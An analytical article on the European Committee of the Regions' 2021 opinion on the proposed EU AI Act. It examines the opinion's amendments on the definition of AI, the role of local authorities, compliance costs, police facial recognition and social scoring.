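# The European Committee of the Regions' opinion on the proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Act

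## How the Committee came to advise on the AI Act, 2018 to 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the two lawmaking institutions, the European Parliament and the Council (in which the national governments sit), adopted it in 2024. While they were working on the draft, the European Committee of the Regions, an EU advisory body of local and regional politicians, gave them advice on it. The Committee adopted this formal advice, called an opinion, on 2 December 2021. *European approach to artificial intelligence* (2021) contains 31 amendments to the legal text and 25 policy recommendations. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts an opinion and presents it, was Guido Rink, a member of the municipal executive of Emmen in the Netherlands.

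Local authorities had a stake in the law largely as customers of AI companies. The Committee noted that many of them use the same AI systems for similar tasks, and that private companies design the vast majority of those systems.

### The Committee and its opinions

The rules of procedure of the Committee of the Regions (2024) require members to hold elected local or regional office or be politically accountable to an elected assembly. Nobody may give them binding instructions.

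The Committee's opinions are not binding. Under Article 307 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), the Parliament, the Council and the Commission must consult the Committee in the cases the Treaty specifies, and may consult it whenever they think it appropriate. The Committee may also issue an opinion on its own initiative. An institution requesting an opinion can set a deadline of a month or more and proceed without the opinion if the deadline passes. Article 307 does not even require an institution to answer an opinion. The Committee's influence therefore comes from persuasion, and its rules make the rapporteur responsible for promoting an opinion after its adoption.

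A draft opinion had to pass two rounds of voting. The Committee's president assigned each incoming document to one of its specialist commissions, which are standing groups of members, separate from the European Commission. AI went to SEDEC, the commission for social policy, education, employment, research and culture. The Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea (2014), the Spanish edition of the EU's official journal, sets out the procedure in force at the time. The specialist commission appointed a rapporteur, who could bring in an expert. After an organising meeting, it debated the draft at no more than two further meetings. Its members voted on amendments and then on the whole text, and the full membership then did the same in plenary.

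The 2014 rules also determined much of the form of Rink's text. An opinion on a draft law should propose changes to the Commission's wording and must take a position on subsidiarity, the principle that the EU acts only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The Committee found that the proposal complied with this principle.

### What the Commission had proposed

The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. The European Commission explained in an accompanying policy paper, *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose and on how severe and probable the possible harm is.

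The proposed Act sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. Article 5 prohibited a few practices, some with exceptions, including some forms of social scoring (rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personal traits). High-risk systems were legal only if they met requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The main duty for chatbots, deepfakes and a few other applications was to tell people they were dealing with a machine or artificial content. All other systems had no new obligations, though companies could sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

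Annex III of the proposal, which lists the areas and uses in which AI systems count as high-risk, matters most to a municipality. The list includes software that assigns pupils to schools, screens job applicants or evaluates whether a resident qualifies for public benefits. The proposal divided the duties for such systems between a provider and a user. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The user, which the adopted Act calls the "deployer", is the organisation that uses the system under its authority. A town hall that buys benefits software is therefore the user, while the resident whose claim the software evaluates is neither provider nor user.

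Before selling a high-risk system to a buyer such as a town hall, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. The provider often does this check itself. It then draws up an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which toys and electrical goods also carry.

Each member state was to designate national supervisory authorities. Their heads and the European Data Protection Supervisor would form an AI Board to advise the Commission on applying the law. The proposal also provided for regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies can develop and test an AI system for a limited time before release.

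### Why the Council asked, and when

The lawmakers did not have to consult the Committee of the Regions. The Commission had based its proposal on Articles 16 and 114 of the treaty, which concern data protection and the internal market and require an opinion only from a different advisory body, the Economic and Social Committee. The Council's secretariat suggested consulting the Committee of the Regions as well. In a note of 15 June 2021, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the secretariat acknowledged that the opinion was "in principle" not required, but thought a consultation appropriate because the law could also affect public and private bodies below national level. It invited the member states' permanent representatives in Brussels to request an opinion "as soon as possible".

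By then the Committee was already at work, as the procedure table at the end of the opinion shows:

| Date in 2021 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 May | Decision by the Committee's Bureau, its steering body |
| 23 June | First discussion in SEDEC |
| 24 June | Referral by the Council |
| 1 October | SEDEC adopts the draft by majority |
| 2 December | The plenary adopts the opinion |

The Bureau made its decision less than two weeks after the Commission published the proposal, and SEDEC held its first discussion a day before the Council's request. The Committee would very likely have produced an opinion without that request, because it had the right to and had been commenting on the EU's AI policy for more than two years.

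This order of events probably explains an inconsistency in the same table. The European Committee of the Regions labelled the text an "own-initiative opinion" but cited Rule 41(a) of its rules of procedure, which covers opinions that another EU institution has requested. Own-initiative opinions come under Rule 41(b). The simplest guess is that the Committee began the work on its own initiative, and that someone updated the rule number but not the label after the request arrived. The mismatch has little legal effect, since Article 307 gives both kinds of opinion the same status.

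The table also lists the text as a "revised opinion" under Rule 57. That rule allowed a specialist commission, with the Bureau's permission, to draft a new version of an earlier opinion on the same subject to react to developments in the legislative procedure. The rapporteur was to stay the same if possible. The earlier opinion is almost certainly the one Rink wrote in 2020.

### The opinions of 2019 and 2020

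The Committee first took up AI in response to the Commission's AI strategy of April 2018. Jan Trei, mayor of the rural municipality of Viimsi in Estonia, was the rapporteur, and the plenary adopted the opinion, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 6 February 2019. Most of its 38 points are about money and skills: larger budgets, better coordination between EU funds, and retraining for people whose jobs AI would change. Its main criticism was that the Commission's measures left out the public sector at local and regional level. The opinion had less on regulation, but it described European legislative proposals as "urgently needed" two years before the Commission made one.

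In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out options for future legislation. It split AI policy into an "ecosystem of excellence" (investment and uptake) and an "ecosystem of trust" (regulation), and the Committee used both phrases from then on. Rink drafted the Committee's response, *Witboek over kunstmatige intelligentie* (2020), which the plenary adopted on 14 October 2020. Its 74 points include no amendments, because there was no legal text to amend yet.

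Rink's first opinion was much more concerned with regulation than Trei's, and in places it was bolder than the opinion that followed. It called for an EU agency for AI to help with supervision and to coordinate AI matters at every level of government, from European to local. A year later, after the Commission had proposed an AI Board, the Committee proposed amendments to the provisions on the Board and did not repeat the call for an agency.

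The 2020 opinion also wanted the Commission to urge all public authorities, including local ones, to strictly assess the effect on fundamental rights when they use AI systems. It said authorities should not use AI surveillance technology until they had the results and had made the necessary changes, especially in urgent situations. On identifying people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features, the Committee agreed with the Commission that the consequences vary with the purpose, context and scope of the use. It asked for a binding quality framework to prevent unlawful discrimination and stigmatisation and supported the Commission's plan for a broad debate, but did not ask for a ban. In a press release that October, the Committee singled out biometric identification as a high-risk application that needed particular attention.

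The European Committee of the Regions' factsheet *Artificial Intelligence* lists as the "impact" of the 2020 opinion several passages in European Parliament texts that go "in the same direction". These passages are evidence of agreement, but both bodies had read the same White Paper and could easily have agreed without either influencing the other. The factsheet also lists an aim that is easier to test, getting local and regional authorities mentioned in the future legal framework. The opinion had failed to achieve this by April 2021, as the proposal did not mention these authorities, and the Committee said in its next opinion that it regretted this.

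### From paragraph to amendment: the definition of AI

The 2021 opinion reused much of the 2020 opinion, most clearly on the definition of AI. In paragraph 33 of the 2020 opinion, the European Committee of the Regions wrote that defining AI must be a continuous process that takes into account the context in which AI operates, keeps pace with developments in society and does not lose sight of the link between the two "ecosystems". In Amendment 2 of the 2021 opinion, the Committee proposed nearly the same sentence as a new recital, which is a numbered paragraph before a law's articles that explains them and guides their interpretation without creating duties itself.

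Paragraph 34 had described an AI system as a set of technical components that connect data, algorithms and computing power to social practices, society, identity and culture. In 2021 the Committee included this description in its amendments to the proposal. Amendment 16 rewrites the definition in Article 3(1), and amendment 30 adjusts Annex I, which lists the techniques the definition refers to.

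| Part of the definition | Commission | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Software | Software |
| Techniques | Those listed in Annex I (machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, statistical methods) | The same, but listed "non-exhaustively" and with regard to "the current state of science" |
| Social element | None | "combined with social practices, identity and culture" |
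| How it works | Not specified | By observing its environment through data collection, interpreting the data, managing knowledge or processing information |
| What it produces | Content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that humans define | The same |

Suppose that a company sells municipalities software that predicts which water pipes will burst, and wants to know whether the law covers it. Under the Commission's wording it has two things to check. Did its engineers use a technique in Annex I, and does the software generate outputs such as predictions? The answers are in the company's own files. (They are also very often yes. Annex I included "statistical approaches", so the definition reached a lot of fairly ordinary software.)

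Under the Committee's wording, the company must also ask whether its product is "combined with social practices, identity and culture". It is hard to see what would count as evidence either way. The phrase changes nothing if any software in use counts as part of some social practice. But lawyers tend to treat words in a definition as real conditions, and read that way the phrase narrows the law, because the company can argue that water pipes have no identity or culture and that its product is therefore not an AI system. The Committee can't have wanted that, since its stated reasons all concern keeping up with AI's growing impact on society.

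Timing is also a problem. The provider has to decide whether the law applies, and do the conformity assessment, before the first sale, but the social practices around a system differ from one town hall to the next.

A court would probably choose the harmless reading. But suppliers need to know which reading applies before a case reaches court, and the proposal provided for fines. In recommendation 17 of the same opinion, the Committee itself stressed the importance of clear drafting.

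The idea behind the amendment is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone decide which products a law covers. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, a paper in the philosophy of technology, draws on earlier work by Kroes and colleagues, who hold that sociotechnical systems are built from technologies, human agents and institutions (in the sense of social rules). A caseworker who approves whatever the software recommends illustrates the point. Such cases are a reason to put duties on the organisations that use AI and to examine what happens after installation.

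Making the list of techniques open-ended is easier to defend. The Commission had also wanted a definition that could cover techniques "not yet known or developed", and Article 4 of its proposal would have let it update Annex I as the technology changed. Suppliers could then have checked that closed list to see whether a new technique was covered. The Committee's open list might cover a new technique from the first day, but the Committee offered no general test for what belongs on it besides the existing examples, so a court would have to decide by analogy. The lawmakers eventually dropped the list of techniques from the definition.

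### The make-up of the opinion

Of the 31 amendments, 14 concern articles, two concern annexes and 15 concern recitals, which create no duties by themselves. Several of the recital amendments have a counterpart among the articles. For instance, the Committee asked in both places that people should always be told when they are interacting with an AI system. Other recital amendments have no such counterpart, including Amendment 14, which would give local and regional authorities access to documentation where they need it for their mandate.

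The 25 recommendations, which address policy rather than the legal text, are just as unevenly spread. Eighteen are under the heading "Ecosystem of trust" and four under "Ecosystem of excellence", with one each on information campaigns, administrative burden, and proportionality and subsidiarity. Trei's opinion had been mostly about investment. Investment still comes first in the 2021 list, which repeats Rink's 2020 sentence about local authorities being "best placed" to encourage it, but by then the Committee was writing mainly about regulation.

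## What the opinion asked for local and regional authorities

In recommendation 5, the European Committee of the Regions objected that local and regional authorities were missing from the text of the Commission's proposal. The proposal would still have placed obligations on them. For example, a municipality using AI software to administer benefits would have had to follow the provider's instructions, oversee the system and keep its logs.

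A reference to local authorities would not have changed those duties, but they had no part in administering the law, because the proposal gave supervision and the seats on the AI Board to national bodies. According to *Europese aanpak van kunstmatige intelligentie*, the European Committee of the Regions' factsheet on the opinion, the Committee wanted the law to recognise local and regional authorities as guardians of citizens' rights and advisers to the national authorities, among other roles. Nine amendments deal with this.

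| Amendment | Provision | What the Committee added |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Recital 48 | Public authorities "at all levels of governance" can oversee high-risk systems |
| 12 | Recital 76 | The Board's members reflect the interests of European society, and the Board is gender-balanced |
| 13 | Recital 77 | Local and regional authorities receive supervisory or enforcement tasks where the member state sees fit |
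| 14 | Recital 79 | They have access to documentation where they need it for their mandate |
| 15 | Recital 83 | Confidentiality also applies to cooperation at regional and local level |
| 26 | Article 57(1) | They can receive invitations to Board meetings |
| 27 | Article 58 | The Board's exchange of expertise includes them |
| 28 | Article 59(1) | The same as amendment 13, but in an article |
| 29 | Article 69(3) | They can draw up codes of conduct |

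Only the last four concern articles and could create rights or duties by themselves.

### The Board and supervision

Under the Commission's Article 57, national authorities whose heads did not sit on the Board could attend its meetings by invitation when a topic was relevant to them. Amendment 26 adds regional and local authorities to those who may receive an invitation. A city could then join a discussion of benefits software, but it would have no seat and no right to insist on being there. This is a modest change given the Committee's stated reason for it, which was that local authorities should be able to take part in monitoring AI systems and report on how they work in practice. (Two weeks later Eurocities, a network of cities, asked for official consultation rights in the Board, as the slides of Living-in.eu's *The impact of the Artificial Intelligence Act proposal on European cities*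 (2021) show.)

Amendment 27 may have been more useful to regional and local authorities. Article 58 stated that the Board "shall" collect and share expertise and best practices among member states. The amendment would have added regional and local authorities to that sentence, giving the Board a duty to include them.

Amendment 12 called for gender balance on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, but it could have done little to achieve it. Each government chooses the head of its own supervisory authority, and nobody chooses the Board as a whole. If most of those heads are men, most of the Board will be too, and a recital gives no one the power to change that. The proposal left some room by letting an authority send an "equivalent high-level official" instead of its head. The Committee also wanted the members to reflect interests such as climate, health and social inclusion, but it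 did not propose changing Article 57's rule on who the members are.

Amendments 13 and 28 leave national governments to decide whether local and regional authorities get supervisory tasks. A municipality that wanted to inspect local employers' hiring software would not gain the right to do so. The amendments would mainly clarify that governments can delegate these tasks, which may have been unclear because the Commission's text mentioned only "national competent authorities".

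One problem with delegation is that a municipality may itself use the kind of system it is supposed to supervise. Article 59(1) required national competent authorities to be organised to safeguard their objectivity and impartiality. The Committee placed its new sentence directly after this requirement but did not extend the requirement to local authorities. It also explained that local authorities "must receive support and training" for such tasks, but did not include this in the amendment.

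Amendment 14 is narrow because the recital concerns authorities that supervise the application of EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. A local anti-discrimination office might qualify, but a town hall that only wants to know how the software it bought works would not.

The Committee's only explanation of amendment 9 is "Self-explanatory", but the amendment is unclear. A municipality that uses a high-risk system was already supposed to oversee it. If the amendment means that any public authority should be able to oversee any high-risk system, including a private company's, it would place a large new demand on the designers of these systems. The Committee did not include that demand in its amendments to Article 14, which contains the binding rules on human oversight.

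Under the Commission's text, providers and their organisations would write codes of conduct, possibly with users involved. Amendment 29 would let a municipality initiate a code for a system it uses but does not provide. The codes are voluntary, though, and cities could already write their own rules. According to an April 2022 position paper from the Association of Netherlands Municipalities (VNG), Amsterdam, Utrecht, The Hague and Rotterdam already had policies on documenting their algorithms and had developed a common standard for public algorithm registers.

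### Who interprets the rules

The Committee's best argument for a local role is that many authorities buy the same systems. Suppose one company sells benefits software to 200 municipalities. While building it, the company must decide what the law's terms mean in practice, for instance how much a caseworker must be able to see and change for human oversight to be adequate. Either the company itself or a notified body (an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments) then checks that decision, and all 200 municipalities work with the result.

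In recommendation 20, the European Committee of the Regions noted that companies and notified bodies were interpreting both European and national rules, and that this affected how local authorities work. It also became difficult to tell how far the software took local policy into account. Dutch municipalities had the same experience. Their association, VNG, wrote that companies build their interpretation of national rules into the software municipalities buy, while the municipality is responsible if the result violates human rights.

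The Committee's Amendment 23 would require the provider of a high-risk AI system to publish its EU declaration of conformity and a summary of the conformity assessment, so that the public could check that the assessment followed the rules.

A town hall would probably learn little from these documents. The declaration is the provider's own statement that the system complies. The summary could be more useful, but the amendment does not specify its contents, so a page of general assurances might be enough. The documents also fit poorly with the complaint about local policy, because a conformity assessment covers only the Act's own requirements. It does not check whether the software correctly applies a town's own policy on, say, claimants with debts, so the town would have to settle that in its contract with the supplier.

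In recommendation 21, the Committee also asked for local and regional authorities to help monitor AI systems, report on them and contribute formally to the Commission's evaluation of the law. This second request fits the argument better, because one supplier's bad interpretation would show up in many municipalities at once, and together they could report it. But the Committee proposed no change to the article on evaluation, so lawmakers had no wording to adopt. VNG wanted municipalities involved sooner. It asked for a study during the negotiations of how the Act would affect bodies like them, with room to change the text in response.

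### National exceptions to a uniform law

The Committee also thought that a "one-size-fits-all" approach could make AI systems less effective at meeting local needs. It suggested that member states be able to regulate high-risk systems for overriding reasons of public interest, and drafted amendment 10 to recital 67 for this purpose.

Under the Commission's recital, member states should not create "unjustified obstacles" to high-risk systems that comply with the law and bear the CE marking. The Committee deleted "unjustified", so that the rule covered all obstacles, but added an exception allowing member states to regulate these systems only on the basis of "overriding and duly justified public and national security interests".

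The size of the exception depends on how the phrase is read. If it means public security and national security, the exception would cover some police systems but would not help a municipality worried about its benefits software. If it means any sufficiently important public interest, the wording in recommendation 20, a government could demand an additional national test for software that had already passed the European one, and the supplier might need a separate version for that country.

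In its summary, the European Parliament lists a single market for trustworthy AI and the prevention of market fragmentation among the proposal's aims. Rink agreed with the aim of preventing fragmentation. In a European Committee of the Regions press release, he called the Act "in principle a useful tool to avoid fragmentation" and added that consulting local and regional authorities on the use of high-risk systems was imperative. Uniform rules are compatible with such consultation but much harder to reconcile with a broad national power to regulate.

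Article 114 of the treaty, one of the proposal's two legal bases, already allowed a member state to keep existing stricter rules on certain grounds, including public security, if it notified the Commission, which could reject them. The Committee's exception has no such check. But amendment 10 changes only a recital, and a recital cannot give a member state a power that the articles withhold. The Committee also kept a passage in recital 1 that bars member states from restricting AI systems unless the Regulation explicitly authorises it. A court would probably have given amendment 10 little weight. Even if it had worked, the new power would have gone to national governments, and a municipality would have gained only if its government used that power on the municipality's behalf.

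In Recommendation 25, the European Committee of the Regions found that the proposal complied with subsidiarity and proportionality, and that EU action had clear added value. This makes the amendment look even stranger, because much of that value lay in having one set of rules, and a broad exception gives up some of it. The two positions do not directly contradict each other, since one can accept that the EU should legislate and still want exceptions.

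The evidence for the finding was also fairly thin. The Committee pointed out that the Commission's impact assessment had a section on subsidiarity, and that no national parliament had sent a reasoned opinion (a formal objection on subsidiarity grounds) by the deadline of 2 September 2021. Neither fact shows whether the rules suited local government. The opinion's procedure table lists the Committee's own subsidiarity consultation as "N/A".

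### Sandboxes, living labs and accidental providers

The proposal dealt with regulatory sandboxes in Articles 53 and 54, and the opinion amends neither. Recommendation 22 asks for the right legal, methodological and ethical conditions, and for clear criteria for admitting companies. Given how much the Committee wanted a local role elsewhere, it is surprising that it did not ask for municipalities to be able to enter a sandbox or help run one. (The same recommendation asks for the Act to be added to the EU directive on representative actions, so that consumer organisations could enforce it in court.)

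In Recommendation 7, the Committee asks for clearer definitions of "provider" and "user" when systems are tested in living labs outside sandboxes. In a living lab, companies, researchers, public authorities and residents develop and try out a system together in a real setting, such as a neighbourhood. For example, a city might supply its case files, a university train a model on them, a company build the software and residents test it. The company seems the natural provider, but the proposal's definition also fits the city if it commissioned the work and launches the result under its own name.

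Providers and users of high-risk systems have very different duties. According to the Commission's presentation in the Living-in.eu slides, a provider must, among other things, run a quality management system, write the technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment and monitor it after release. A user mainly has to follow the instructions, oversee the system, keep logs and report serious incidents.

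A municipality could become a provider even without running a living lab. VNG warned that an unclear text might accidentally make a municipality the provider of a system it had bought, leaving it with the conformity assessment and other paperwork that belong to the developer. VNG did not explain how, but Article 28 of the proposal shows some of the ways. Anyone who put a high-risk system into service under their own name, changed its intended purpose or substantially modified it took over the provider's obligations. A town that retrains bought software on its own case files may have substantially modified it, though its staff may think of this as ordinary configuration.

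VNG's evidence that municipalities end up with such costs comes from a data protection case. In April 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the municipality of Enschede EUR 600,000 for using wifi tracking to measure how busy the city centre was. Many other municipalities then stopped their crowd-monitoring projects. According to VNG, the counters did not comply with data protection law for technical reasons, and municipalities paid for the fine, the new counters and the replacement work. The case does not indicate how a court would read the AI Act's definitions, but it shows why buyers wanted the supplier's responsibility set out in writing.

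The Committee shared the concern but drafted no amendment to address it. It rewrote the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) but left Article 28 and the definitions of provider and user unchanged.

### What compliance would cost, and for whom

In recommendation 24, the Committee worried that the administrative burden could hinder smaller companies and local and regional authorities in deploying AI. The only evidence it gave, in a footnote, was that certifying an AI system could cost EUR 16,800 to 23,000 on average, or roughly 10 to 14% of development costs. VNG later repeated the concern and the footnote.

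These figures imply a development cost of about EUR 165,000, since 16,800 is 10% of 168,000 and 23,000 is 14% of about 164,000. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), the source of the figures, assumed EUR 170,000, and rounding explains the difference. The study, done for the Commission, also estimated several other costs, which the Committee did not cite.

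| Cost to the provider | Estimate | In the cited figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Examination of one system by a notified body, with the paperwork for it | EUR 16,800–23,000 | Yes |
| Meeting the requirements on data, documentation, oversight and so on | EUR 29,277 a year | No |
| A new quality management system and the assessment of one product under it, for a company with 100 employees | EUR 193,000–330,000, then EUR 71,400 a year | No |
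| Outside legal advice | Not estimated | No |

The upper figure of EUR 23,000 consists of EUR 4,800 for 150 hours of in-house paperwork and EUR 18,200 for the notified body. The lower figure applies when the product already needs an assessment under another law and the two assessments can share work. Benefits software usually needs no such assessment, so the upper figure would apply.

Renda and colleagues modelled the procedure on the EU's rules for medical devices, under which a notified body examines the product. Under the proposal, a provider of benefits software would have assessed its own system instead. The footnote therefore gives the cost of a step that the law would not have required for the systems municipalities care about most, and omits the cost of the compliance work and quality management system that it would have required. (About a third of the start-up cost of that quality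 management system is for outside audits and reviews, which a provider assessing itself could also skip.) All of these numbers are rough. Experts at a workshop for the study thought the assumed wage of EUR 32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and notified bodies rarely examined software in this way.

The provider pays these costs first and passes them on to municipalities through the price. The Committee's own observation about shared systems suggests that each municipality's share could be small. If 200 municipalities buy the same software, a certification cost of EUR 23,000 comes to EUR 115 each, and even the highest start-up estimate, EUR 330,000, comes to EUR 1,650 each. Renda and colleagues argued that small businesses buying certified standard systems would not pay for the assessment directly, but that those buying customised systems should count as co-developers and take part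 in it. By the same logic, the municipalities most exposed to these costs are those that have a system built or adapted for themselves. They are also the most likely to become providers.

Recommendation 16 might have reduced the burden somewhat. It asks for an authority that would advise in advance on what the law's provisions mean, including in relation to data protection law. Amendment 31 could also have spared some municipalities work by counting benefits software as high-risk only if it both evaluates claims and decides on them. Amendment 24, however, would add a substantial new duty.

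Under that amendment, every user of a high-risk system would have to make an ethical assessment before putting it into use. The user would specify the system's purpose, the values involved, the weight given to each and whether the system reflected them. The user would also have to be able to explain the system's possible impact on people and society, and to assess its actual impact for as long as it was in use.

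There is a good case for this, because a supplier cannot know what each town wants from its benefits policy. Writing down a purpose and an order of values would make the town choose them before the software's design determines them by default. It would also give the town something to hold the supplier to, which the published summary in amendment 23 probably would not. As a legal duty it is weak, because the amendment sets no standard that an assessment could fail and does not require the town to publish the assessment or send it to anyone. A town could still use a system after recording that it did not implement the town's values.

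The cost of ethical assessment would also rise with the number of buyers, unlike the cost of certification. If 200 buyers use the same software, one conformity assessment covers them all, but amendment 24 would require 200 ethical assessments, each with its own follow-up. Municipalities could share templates, but each would have to weigh the values itself for the assessment to be meaningful.

VNG's agenda for 2022 to 2026 called for an ethical impact assessment of every digitalisation project, but VNG also wanted developers to cover the technical, legal and ethical risks of their products. It said municipalities would accept slower and initially more expensive technology in return. The larger Dutch municipalities already struggled with the technical side of their AI experiments, and VNG expected smaller ones to find it much harder. The Committee did not estimate the cost of its ethical assessments,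 and amendment 24 does not exempt small municipalities.

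## What the opinion asked on biometric identification, social scoring and high-risk systems

Most of the remaining amendments concern people subject to AI systems, such as passers-by filmed by cameras or residents claiming benefits. On cameras, however, the Committee still mainly asked for local authorities to have a role.

### Live facial recognition by the police

Article 5 of the proposal barred the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in publicly accessible spaces. It made exceptions where the technology was strictly necessary for one of three aims:

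- to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children
- to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to people's lives or safety
- to find suspects in crimes from an EU list that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years

A member state first had to pass a law allowing such use. A court or an independent administrative authority then had to authorise each use, although in urgent cases the police could start without authorisation and request it later.

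The European Committee of the Regions kept all three exceptions. Its amendment 18 would require national law to provide for consulting the local or regional authority before the police use such a system. Where the police cannot reasonably wait, they would have to inform the authority immediately. Amendments 3 and 4 put similar requests in recitals. The Committee reasoned that local and regional authorities are responsible for managing and monitoring public space.

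Consulting the municipality could be useful. If the police want to look for a robbery suspect with the cameras around a railway station, for example, the municipality may know that a demonstration will pass those cameras the same afternoon, while the judge reading the request may not. But the municipality could not stop the search, and the amendment does not oblige the police to pass its objections on to the judge. Prior consultation would also be fairly rare and mainly limited to searches for suspects, because an imminent threat is urgent almost by definition and so are most searches for missing children.

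Amendment 4 both tightens and loosens the text. The Commission's recital limited urgent, unauthorised uses to the "absolute minimum necessary", and the Committee applied this limit to every use. It also deleted the statement that the police should explain why they could not request authorisation earlier. The deletion is odd, because the explanation helps a judge tell a real emergency from poor planning, and it may well have been accidental. Neither change would have had much effect, since Article 5 already required every use to be strictly necessary and every claim of urgency to be "duly justified".

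The EU's data protection authorities wanted much stricter rules. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021*, issued in June 2021, called for a general ban on AI that recognises faces, gait, voices or other human features in publicly accessible spaces, in any context.

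The EDPB and EDPS mainly argued that the systems were disproportionate, because the cameras have to process everyone who walks through a station to find a few people. They also thought the proposed prohibition was too narrow. It covered only identification without significant delay, although identifying protesters from recordings a day later could also deter people from protesting. It did not cover private security companies. They expected that there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running the systems continuously.

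Consultation does little to address any of these objections. A local authority that is told about a search in advance cannot make the cameras scan only the suspect, and amendment 18 does not apply to recordings or to private companies.

The argument for keeping exceptions is that a complete ban would also prevent the police from using the technology to find an abducted child. The proposal's limits on time and place, and the separate authorisation for each use, were supposed to prevent continuous surveillance, but their effect would have depended on how strictly judges applied them. The EDPB and EDPS predicted that these conditions would not be enough, and the Committee did not discuss the question. The ban that the EDPB and EDPS proposed is so broad that, read literally, it would cover a phone that recognises its owner's face in a park, though their argument was about identification at a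 distance.

City governments were closer to the data protection authorities than to the Committee. The day after the Commission presented its proposal, Laia Bonet, deputy mayor of Barcelona, called for an outright European ban on biometric recognition, according to Eurocities' *First AI regulation* (2021). The Living-in.eu slides show that by December Eurocities wanted to ban mass biometric identification in public spaces only until someone had verified that the systems respect fundamental rights. Its policy adviser Federica Bordelot added in Eurocities' *Cities discuss regulation of AI and its many challenges* (2022) that the systems should also be compatible with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

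A temporary ban puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the technology, without ruling it out permanently. But Eurocities did not specify who would verify the systems, or how. If the EDPB and EDPS were right that scanning a crowd to find a few people is disproportionate, no system would pass and the ban would become permanent.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which the lawmakers did have to consult, also favoured a ban. Its *Regulation on artificial intelligence* proposed one covering privately as well as publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions only for "very specific cases". This could have been close to the Commission's text for the police, but much stricter for a shopping centre that wants to recognise known shoplifters.

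### Social scoring

The Commission's ban on social scoring, in Article 5(1)(c), covered ratings of people's trustworthiness by public authorities or on their behalf. It applied only if the score led to people being treated badly in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that was unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour.

In recommendation 13, the European Committee of the Regions was "highly sceptical" of these conditions, because it is extremely difficult to establish that either is met. Amendment 17 replaces them with two separate bans. Point (c) prohibits scoring "for general purposes" outright, without requiring proof of harm. Point (d) covers scoring for a specific purpose, which the amendment defines as scoring in a context related to the one the data came from. It prohibits such scoring only if there is no human oversight and the score leads to unjustified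 or disproportionate treatment, which is one of the two conditions the Committee had called hard to establish.

A hypothetical municipality uses software to score benefit claimants for fraud risk from their benefits records, such as late forms and past overpayments, and an official signs off on each decision to suspend payments. In a real case, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, lists the algorithms of Rotterdam's welfare authorities among its documented cases of concern. In the hypothetical, a fraud score is assumed to count as a rating of trustworthiness, which the supplier would probably dispute.

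| What the municipality does | Commission's text | Committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends payments without good reason; an official signs off | Bans it | Allows it, if signing off counts as oversight |
| Does the same with no official involved | Bans it | Bans it |
| Adds parking fines and school absences to the score, and suspends payments; an official signs off | Bans it | Unclear |
| Rates the general trustworthiness of all residents, with no bad treatment so far | Allows it | Bans it |

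The Committee's text is stricter than the Commission's on general ratings, the kind of scoring people usually have in mind when they worry about social credit. It would let a supervisor act when a municipality buys the system, before anyone loses anything. It is also stricter on ratings of groups. A municipality that scored streets instead of residents could argue that the Commission's wording, which referred to evaluating "natural persons", did not apply to it.

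Amendment 17 is looser than the Commission's text on ordinary fraud scoring. Under the Commission's text, an unjustified suspension was enough for the ban to apply, whoever signed it. Under the amendment, the municipality could defend the suspension by saying that it had human oversight. The amendment does not say how much oversight is enough, so an official who approves 200 suspensions in a morning has nominally overseen all of them.

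The Committee almost certainly did not intend this. Its stated reason for the amendment is that scoring for a specific purpose should be allowed only if there is human oversight and the scoring does not violate dignity, non-discrimination, equality or justice. By that reasoning, scoring that lacks either safeguard should be illegal, but the amendment bans it only if it lacks both. Putting "or" between the two conditions would have fixed most of the problem. In the press release, Rink likewise wanted "much stronger safeguards" against scoring and room to use AI with human oversight to improve services.

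The municipality's score may fall outside both bans. Its single purpose is to find benefit fraud, but it also uses data from unrelated areas, such as parking fines and school absences, so it does not fit the Committee's definition of specific-purpose scoring. Whether it counts as scoring for general purposes is unclear, because the amendment does not define that phrase. The phrase comes from the Commission's recital 17, which describes such systems as using behaviour "in multiple contexts", and a court could rely on this to ban the score. But a supplier could argue that a score with only one use is not general.

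Both texts left private companies free to score people for their own purposes. The EDPB and EDPS wanted to prohibit every type of social scoring, since social media and cloud companies also have the data to do it, and the EESC wanted the ban to cover private organisations and semi-public authorities. On 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU produced a compromise text that extended the ban to private actors. The Committee voted three days later on a draft that SEDEC had approved in October, which may be why its amendment did not include this extension.

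Amendment 17 moves the rule on police biometrics from point (d) to point (e), but amendment 18 still refers to point (d). Read literally, amendment 18 would let member states authorise live facial recognition only for the objectives listed in the new point (d), the ban on specific-purpose scoring, which lists none. Anyone adopting the amendments would have noticed and corrected this.

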